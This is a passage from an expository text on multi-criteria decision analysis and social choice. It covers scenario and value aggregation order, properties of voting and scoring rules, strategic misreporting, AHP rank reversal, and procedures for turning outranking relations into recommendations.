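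Mongin and Pivato leave one way to avoid this problem, which is to let the group's ranking of results vary with the scenario. For the bet between Ann and Ben, the group could count Ann's points four times as much as Ben's in s, and Ben's four times as much as Ann's in t. It would then approve the bet whichever order of combining it used. But if s occurs, the group has to justify to Ben counting his loss for less because he had thought s unlikely.

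The theorem covers only weak orders over numbers that vary continuously, so it doesn't apply to majority votes or outranking relations. It also concerns rankings of all possible tables, and two routes that rank some tables differently may still agree about the few alternatives on a client's list. Computing both takes little work, and if they recommend the same alternative, the client doesn't have to decide which order to use.

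### Values and scenarios in practice

When the two routes disagree, Li and colleagues suggest a default. They rank kinds of source by how plausible it is that preferences within one source are independent of the others. Scenarios with known probabilities come first, then those with unknown probabilities, then people, then points in time. Values can go anywhere below the scenarios, depending on which values they are. Scenarios come first because only one of them will happen. A meal today can spoil the enjoyment of the same meal tomorrow, but what would have happened in a harsh winter has no physical effect on anyone in a mild one. The economist Paul Samuelson had doubted that preferences should be independent across scenarios, but changed his mind in 1952 after reflecting on the words "mutually exclusive".

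On this argument, an analyst should combine everything else within each scenario before combining the scenarios. For people and scenarios, this order favours Broome's judgement over Diamond's, other things being equal. Diamond's supporters can answer that Ben's lost chance is a real loss even though it does not appear in any scenario. Li and colleagues accept that other considerations can override their ranking.

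For values and scenarios the default is easier to defend. Suppose a client is choosing between two heating systems, a mild and a harsh winter are equally likely, and the scores run from 0 to 100:

| | Mild winter (cost, security of supply) | Harsh winter (cost, security of supply) |
|---|---|---|
| System A | 90, 90 | 10, 10 |
| System B | 90, 10 | 10, 90 |

If the analyst first averages each value over the two winters, both systems score 50 on cost and 50 on security, and no later step can distinguish them. If the analyst instead combines the two values within each winter first, taking the square root of their product because the client dislikes unbalanced results, system A scores 90 in one winter and 10 in the other, while system B scores 30 in both. System A has the higher average, 50 against 30, but a client who dislikes risk may prefer the certain 30. Averaging each value first hides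 this choice because it discards the information about which results occur together.

Leaving the scenarios until last also helps when nobody can agree on their likelihoods. The analyst can stop after combining the values and show the client one ranking for each scenario. If the same system comes first in every scenario, the client doesn't need probabilities to choose it.

Theodor Stewart, Simon French and Jesus Rios proposed a different approach in a 2013 review of how analysts combine multiple criteria with scenario planning. They treat each pair of a value and a scenario as a separate source, which they call a metacriterion, so "security of supply in a harsh winter" is one source and "security of supply in a mild winter" is another. This suits cases in which the importance of a value changes with the scenario. For instance, spare heating capacity may be worth far more in a harsh winter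 than the probability of such a winter would suggest, and a single weight for capacity could not represent this.

Colorni and Tsoukiàs likewise note that when preferences at one level depend on another level, the analyst may have to combine both in a single step, cutting across their cube instead of following its edges. The analyst then doesn't have to choose which to combine first.

The approach requires more of the client. Five values and four scenarios make twenty sources, each with its own weight. People tend to give more total weight to whatever the analyst splits into more parts, and this danger grows with so many sources. Each weight also mixes likelihood with importance, so the analyst can't easily update it when the weather forecast changes. It is safer to ask how important each value would be if the scenario were certain to occur, and to obtain the likelihoods separately. If the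 analyst then simply adds the twenty scores, the total can't reflect any dislike of unbalanced results. With equal weights on the four pairs in the table, systems A and B tie again.

Stakeholders and values have no such default, because all the stakeholders exist and all the values apply at once. The reason stakeholders disagree is a better guide to the order. If two hospital managers disagree about how much experience a nurse has, they are estimating the same fact, and they should settle it before anyone weighs experience against motivation. If they agree on the facts but disagree about how much experience matters, each manager should reach an overall judgement first, because combining their views value by value would lose the connection between each manager's scores and priorities.

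The layout of the questions can also influence which route a client takes. Li and colleagues observe that describing an option scenario by scenario ("if the winter is harsh, you get the following") encourages people to combine results within scenarios, while describing it value by value encourages them to average each value first. They present this as a way to steer people, and mention that a planner could use it to win public acceptance for a policy. An analyst who wants to learn what the client thinks should describe the options both ways. If the client's ranking of systems A and B changes, the analyst can show the two descriptions side by side and ask which ranking the client wants to keep.

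## Which properties should the rule and its result have?

Several rules usually remain after the first four checks. For example, majority comparison, Borda's rule and Kemeny's rule can all work from rankings alone. But for Condorcet's sixty sources, majority comparison returns a cycle, and the other two rules disagree about second place. Colorni and Tsoukiàs therefore add a fifth check, on the properties that the method and its result should have. These properties depend partly on whether the sources are stakeholders, values or scenarios.

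### Six properties

Anonymity is May's condition that it makes no difference which source holds which preference. Citizens in an election can insist on it. Alice can't apply it to her scenarios, because she thinks rejection is more than twice as likely as the other two combined. Bouyssou and colleagues call anonymity irrelevant for values if the client considers some more important than others.

Neutrality means that the names of the alternatives and their order on the list make no difference. Parliaments give it up when they vote on amendments in sequence, with the winner of each vote facing the next proposal. In the running example, if the first vote is between x and y, x wins and then loses to z. If it is between y and z, x is the final winner, and if it is between x and z, y is. The last alternative to enter wins in each case, so whoever sets the agenda decides the result. With four alternatives,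 the final winner can even be one that every voter ranks below another alternative. Suppose three voters rank them b, a, d, c; c, b, a, d; and a, d, c, b. If the first vote is between a and b, b wins but then loses to c, and c loses to d. The final winner is d, although all three voters prefer a to d.

Monotonicity means that an alternative can't fall in the overall relation because a source has moved it up. Shortlisting can violate this. Suppose 17 people rank three options, the analyst keeps the two with the most first places, and a majority decides between them:

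| Number of people | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 6 | a, b, c |
| 5 | c, a, b |
| 4 | b, c, a |
| 2 | b, a, c |

Option a can lose because two people come to like it more. At first, a and b have six first places each, and a beats b by 11 to 6. If the last two people then move a up to first place, b has only four first places and drops out, and c beats a by 9 to 8.

The other three properties are resistance to manipulation, stability and explainability. A rule resists manipulation if no source can get a result it prefers by misreporting its preferences. It is stable if adding or removing an alternative doesn't change how the others compare. It is explainable if the people concerned can understand how it produced the result.

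| Property | Stakeholders | Values | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Suits citizens, but not always experts who differ in knowledge | Only if all values are equally important | Only if all scenarios are equally likely |
| Neutrality | Yes, unless the group has agreed to protect the status quo | Yes | Yes, unless the client will leave the status quo only for a sure improvement |
| Monotonicity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
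| Resistance to manipulation | Yes, when they have something to gain | Matters only for whoever supplies the measurements | Matters only for whoever supplies the forecasts |
| Stability | Less urgent if the list is final | Urgent, because the list keeps changing | Urgent for the same reason, and splitting a scenario should not matter either |
| Explicability | For everyone whose preferences count | For the client and anyone affected by the trade-offs | For the client, who should see what the likelihoods did |

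Only monotonicity applies without qualification to stakeholders, values and scenarios alike. Two analysts with identical tables of preferences may therefore have good reasons to want different rules, which further limits the claim that the three kinds of source pose one problem.

### Misreporting

Suppose the sources in the running example are committee members who score each option from 0 to 100, and the highest total wins. With honest scores, y beats x by 220 to 135. Member 1 prefers x and could report 100, 1 and 0 for x, y and z instead of 70, 60 and 0. The totals would then be 165, 161 and 125, and x would win. Nobody could detect this from member 1's ranking of the options, which is the same as with honest scores.

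Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that changing the rule can't eliminate the incentive to misreport preferences. If a rule picks a single winner, accepts every profile of rankings, and each of at least three alternatives can win under some profile, then either the rule always picks the favourite of one particular source, or there is a profile in which some source gains by misreporting. Gibbard's version also covers ballots that ask for scores.

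The theorem has several limits. With two alternatives, majority voting gives nobody a reason to lie. The same is true with more alternatives if preferences are single-peaked and the rule picks the median favourite. When the three bears choose warm porridge this way, Papa bear would like it hotter, but he has already named the hottest option, and naming a colder one would either change nothing or make the porridge colder. Drawing one stakeholder at random and following their ranking also gives nobody a reason to lie, though few clients would accept it.

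The theorem also shows only that some profile allows manipulation, not how often such profiles occur or whether anyone knows enough about the others' preferences to exploit them. A member of a five-person committee that has argued for weeks probably knows enough, but a voter in a national election probably doesn't.

Misreporting preferences can also improve the result. Bouyssou and colleagues describe a two-round election in which ten voters rank four candidates in the order b, a, c, d, six rank them c, a, d, b and five rank them a, d, b, c. If everyone is honest, b and c reach the second round and b wins. If the six pretend that a is their favourite, a wins in the first round with 11 votes out of 21. This corrects a fault in the rule, because a majority prefers a to each of the other candidates, yet honest voting fails to elect a. In another of their examples, two voters prevent their least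 preferred candidate from winning by abstaining.

When the rule combines values such as safety rather than stakeholders' preferences, someone can still lie about the inputs, as when a firm supplies false noise estimates for its own site. The client can guard against this by checking the estimates, since measurements and forecasts are much easier to check than other people's preferences.

### When a copy changes the winner

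The analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, is one of the most popular methods in decision aiding. For each criterion, the client compares the alternatives in pairs, saying for instance that one is three times as good as another. AHP converts these comparisons into scores, which in the original version add up to 1 on each criterion.

In 1983 Belton and Gear published an example in which adding a copy of the best alternative makes it lose. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discussion for the Belton-Gear Normalization of Analytic Hierarchy Process*, reproduce a version with three equally important criteria:

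| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Overall score | Overall score with d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 9 | 8 | 0.451 | 0.365 |
| b | 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.470 | 0.289 |
| c | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.079 | 0.057 |
| d, a copy of b | 9 | 1 | 9 | | 0.289 |

At first b leads. On criterion 1 the three numbers add up to 11, so b scores 9/11. Once d, a copy of b, joins, they add up to 20, and b scores only 9/20. On criterion 2, where a is strong, the total rises only from 11 to 12, so a's score falls only from 9/11 to 9/12. The copy lowers scores most on the criteria where b does well, so a takes the lead. Analysts call this rank reversal.

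In *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, Dyer (1990) concluded that the method's rankings are arbitrary. He attributed this to the principle that the client can weight the criteria without considering how the options score on them. Morton warned against this mistake when he compared weights to exchange rates. The scale on criterion 1 has changed, so its weight should have changed too.

Belton and Gear first proposed dividing by the best score on each criterion instead of the total. In the example, a then scores 2 and b about 2.11, and adding a copy of b makes no difference. But a new alternative can still change the order of the existing ones if it sets a new maximum. If e is added with scores of 18, 1 and 1, the other alternatives' scores on criterion 1 are halved. The totals become 1.94 for a, 1.61 for b and 1.22 for e, so adding e moves a ahead of b even though e ranks below both.

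Belton and Gear then suggested adjusting the weights whenever a scale changes. Peng and colleagues object that the result depends on the order in which the alternatives are added. In their example, A trails B by 63 to 67 if the list starts with A, but leads by 28 to 18 if it starts with B. Their arithmetic is right, but the fault lies in the starting weights. The method gives the criteria equal weights while only one alternative is on the list, so the rates of exchange between criteria depend on which alternative that is. In each order, adding the third alternative leaves the comparison between A and B unchanged. A client who states the rates directly avoids the problem.

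Saaty thought that reversals can be legitimate. In *Addressing with Brevity Criticisms of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, Saaty, Vargas and Whitaker (2009) repeat a story about a woman choosing between two hats in the only shop in a small town. She leans towards hat a until the assistant finds another just like it, then buys hat b because she doesn't want to meet somebody wearing the same hat. Saaty and his coauthors recommend the original scoring when uniqueness matters and, when it doesn't, a version that fixes the scale using the first set of alternatives and lets later ones score above 1.

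The story shows that a sensible person's choice can change when a copy appears, but not that the original scoring is the right way to represent this. The woman cares about being the only one with her hat, and an analyst could add that as a value. Saaty and colleagues reply that the assessment of each alternative would then depend on which others exist. That is true, but the dependence would be visible, and the client could say how much it matters. The original scoring penalises copies by an amount nobody chose, even in decisions such as choosing a factory site, where uniqueness may not matter.

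Kazibudzki (2022), in *The AHP Phenomenon of Rank Reversal Demystified*, dismisses the 1983 example for another reason. He argues that AHP priorities are estimates with random errors, so an example that treats them as exact proves nothing. The initial gap between b and a is small enough to be noise. But the same judgements are used before and after the copy is added, so errors in them can't explain why the order changes.

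*On rank reversal in decision analysis* (2009) finds the same problem in Borda's method, simple weighted sums and several other methods, and Wang and Triantaphyllou (2008) examine it in the ELECTRE methods. They report that models which multiply scores avoid most such irregularities. In the example above, the products are 72 for a and 81 for b, and rescaling a criterion multiplies both by the same number. But multiplying also changes what is being compared. If the three criteria are sums of money, the client wants their total, which is 18 for a and 19 for b.

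A client who needs complete stability can also ask for a rating instead of a ranking. Colorni and Tsoukiàs distinguish ranking, which compares alternatives with each other, from rating, which compares each one with an outside standard. If a hospital rates nurses as suitable or unsuitable against fixed requirements, a new applicant can't change the other nurses' ratings.

### Turning the overall relation into advice

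A stable and monotonic way of comparing pairs may still produce a relation full of gaps and cycles. Bouyssou and Vincke, in *Ranking Alternatives on the Basis of Preference Relations*, report that ELECTRE I, the original outranking method, can produce any reflexive relation, given suitable criteria and thresholds. The procedure the analyst applies next therefore has to work on any such relation.

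The kernel is a shortlist of alternatives that don't outrank each other, where at least one of them outranks each alternative left out. Net flow ranks each alternative by the number of alternatives it outranks minus the number that outrank it. Under repeated choice, the analyst removes the alternatives with the highest net flow, recalculates the flows for the rest and repeats. Transitive closure adds the pair (a, c) whenever a chain of comparisons leads from a to c. The closure may still be incomplete, so in the table below the analyst then treats any cycle as a tie and repeatedly removes the alternatives that no other remaining alternative outranks.

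The table applies these procedures to three relations from the running example. The veto threshold is 60 in the first, 80 in the second and above 100 in the third:

| Procedure | Only y outranks z | y outranks z, z outranks x | x outranks y, y outranks z, z outranks x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | x and y | x and y | None |
| Net flow | y, then x, then z | y, then z, then x | All tie |
| Repeated choice | y, then x and z tied | y, then z, then x | All tie |
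| Transitive closure | x and y tied, then z | y, then z, then x | All tie |

In the first relation, x is incomparable to both of the others. Depending on the procedure, it ends up joint first, second or joint last, but the sources' preferences don't support any one of these places over the others. Of the four procedures, the kernel represents these preferences most accurately if the client reads it as Bouyssou suggests in *Outranking Methods*, as a subset likely to contain the best alternatives. On that reading, x is on the shortlist because nothing outranks it, and the next step is to look at it more closely.

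But the second relation shows a weakness of the kernel, which includes x but not z even though z outranks x. The kernel excludes z because y, which is in the kernel, outranks it, and includes x because nothing in the kernel outranks x. A relation without cycles always has exactly one kernel. A cycle of three has none, and a cycle of four has two, each containing two opposite alternatives.

Bouyssou and Vincke compare ranking procedures by the properties they satisfy. Net flow is monotonic, but the ranking of the remaining alternatives can change if the winner drops out. For example, adding an alternative w that is incomparable to the rest to the second relation gives net flows of 1 for y, 0 for z and w, and −1 for x. If y becomes unavailable, z no longer has anything above it and moves ahead of w. This matters to a client whose first choice may fall through, such as an employer whose preferred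 candidate can decline.

Repeated choice avoids that fault but isn't monotonic. Suppose a outranks b and c, b outranks c and d, and d outranks a. The net flows are 1 for a and b, 0 for d and −2 for c. The analyst removes a and b, which leaves c and d tied. Now suppose c improves, so that a no longer outranks it. Only b now has a net flow of 1, so the analyst removes only b. Among the remaining three, d outranks a and so ranks ahead of c. Improving has moved c from a tie with d to a position below it.

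A different drawback of transitive closure is that a third alternative can erase a strict preference between two others. Suppose y is strictly better than z, and w ties with both. Since z is at least as good as w, and w is at least as good as y, the closure makes z at least as good as y, so all three tie. Bouyssou and Vincke cite a proof that no ranking rule can avoid both this effect and its opposite. One of their properties requires a rule to adopt the closure whenever the closure is complete, which here produces a three-way tie. Another requires the rule to ignore w when comparing y and z, because w relates to both in the same way, so y must stay ahead of z.

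One rule they discuss takes the closure of only the strict preferences and then applies repeated choice. It satisfies eight of their nine properties, failing only the one about complete closures. In the last example it ranks y first, with w and z tied behind it, which keeps the clear preference but adds an unsupported one for y over w. The closure procedure in the last row of the table also satisfies eight of the nine, but fails the requirement to ignore w.

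When comparisons have strengths, the closure can be more selective. Markus Schulze's voting method, from the 1990s, gives each chain the strength of its weakest link and, for each pair of options, compares the strongest chain in each direction. Among Condorcet's sixty voters, 33 prefer a to b, but the chain from b through c to a has links of 42 and 35, so its strength is 35 and b ranks above a. The full ranking is b, c, a, as under Kemeny's rule, whereas the simple closure gives a tie.

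Net flow can also add up degrees of credibility, like those in ELECTRE III. Bouyssou and Vincke point out that this treats the sizes of the degrees as meaningful. An analyst who can't say why a credibility of 0.6 is twice as much as 0.3 should use a rule that depends only on the order of the degrees. One such rule ranks each alternative by its weakest comparison, but it can fail to preserve a relation that is already a ranking.

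### Explaining the recommendation

A stakeholder who asks why y beat x will learn little from totals of 220 and 135. A chain of simple swaps may help more. Suppose again that every source has at least a fifth of the total weight, and start from x:

| Step | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start with x | 70 | 0 | 65 |
| Give up 10 points on source 1 for 50 on source 2 | 60 | 50 | 65 |
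| Give up 5 points on source 3 for 50 on source 2 | 60 | 100 | 60 |

The result is y. Each swap involves only two sources and is an improvement under every permitted set of weights. In the first swap, for instance, the loss is at most 10 × 0.6 = 6 and the gain is at least 50 × 0.2 = 10. The 2015 paper on preference swaps justifies necessary comparisons in this way so that a person can check the explanation without knowing the model. Someone who disagrees can point to the swap they would refuse, and the analyst learns something about the weights. The chain relies on preferential independence because each swap is judged without considering the level of the source it leaves unchanged.

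When the rule counts rankings, the steps can be axioms instead. Suppose a fourth source joins the running example and ranks the alternatives x, y, z. Why should x win?

1. The original three rankings treat x, y and z symmetrically, so by anonymity and neutrality all three alternatives must tie.
2. The fourth source alone would choose x.
3. If two groups have winners in common, exactly those should win when the groups merge. The only common winner is x.

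This explains the result of Borda's rule without adding up any ranks. Olivier Cailloux and Ulle Endriss developed a method of this kind for voting rules in 2016. People have to accept the conclusion of such an argument only if they accept its axioms, and other axioms can support a different winner. When 51 voters put a first and 49 put it last, those who favour a can appeal to the majority, and those who favour b can appeal to Young's conditions for Borda's rule. Both explanations are valid, and the client can compare them to see which principle is in dispute.

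Neither kind of explanation proves that the analyst chose the rule for that reason. An analyst could try five rules, pick the one with a convenient winner, and give a tidy explanation without revealing this. Deciding on the properties before computing any results is a better safeguard.

### Is the number of methods finite?

Colorni and Tsoukiàs conclude from their five checks that there are only finitely many basic, or archetypal, methods. Commensurability matters only if differences are measurable, so the first two checks have three possible outcomes: differences are not measurable, measurable but not commensurable, or measurable and commensurable. The checks for independence and negative preferences have two outcomes each, so the first four checks give 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 patterns. A client may or may not require each of six further properties, which brings the total to at most 12 × 64 = 768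 patterns.

The conclusion is correct, but it is only about the number of patterns of answers, and many rules can share one pattern. Majority comparison, Borda's rule and Kemeny's rule all give the same answers to the first four checks. Some patterns fit no rule, because results such as Arrow's exclude certain combinations of properties. Colorni and Tsoukiàs accept that each basic method has many variants, but the choice of variant can determine the recommendation, as it did when a different veto threshold changed which alternatives outranked x.

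The list of properties will probably keep growing, too. In *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*, Mazurek and Calvo (2025) identify a requirement that earlier lists had missed. If people say only which of two items is more important, the ranking should not depend on the number used to represent that answer. Astronauts had compared 20 features of a planned space station near the Moon in this way, with ties allowed. NASA's manual converted "more important" into the number 2 and ran AHP. Mazurek and Calvo took six of the features and found that trash removal ranked just above a room table. When they replaced 2 with 6, the table ranked higher, although the astronauts' answers were the same. Each of the two features had two wins and two losses, and a version of AHP that uses geometric means ties them whichever number is used. A client could reasonably require a rule to pass this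 test.

The yes-or-no answers also leave out some of what clients know. For example, a client may be able to measure differences in cost but not in beauty, or may know that one person's points count at most five times as much as another's. The checks don't cover whether levels are comparable, and adding that question would double the number of patterns from 12 to 24.

The checks are more useful for ruling methods out than for choosing one. A client who can only rank the alternatives on each source has no basis for a weighted sum. A client who refuses to let any advantage offset a grave risk shouldn't use one either, even if every difference is measurable.

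Published selection tools go into more detail. In 2022 Marco Cinelli and colleagues presented software that matches a description of the problem against more than 200 existing methods. The description includes the kind of preference information available, the form the recommendation should take and how the analyst will question the client. The software can return several methods, and when none fits exactly, it helps the analyst see which parts of the description prevent a match. That makes it more practical than a list of 12 patterns for someone who has to pick a method soon. The five checks don't depend on a catalogue, however, so they can also identify a combination for which nobody has yet built a method.

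Both approaches take the client's answers as given, and both often leave more than one candidate rule. The analyst can then run all of them. For Condorcet's sixty sources, Borda's and Kemeny's rules both put b first, so a client who needs only a winner doesn't have to choose between the rules. A client who needs the full ranking has to decide whether c's majority over a matters more than a's better average rank.
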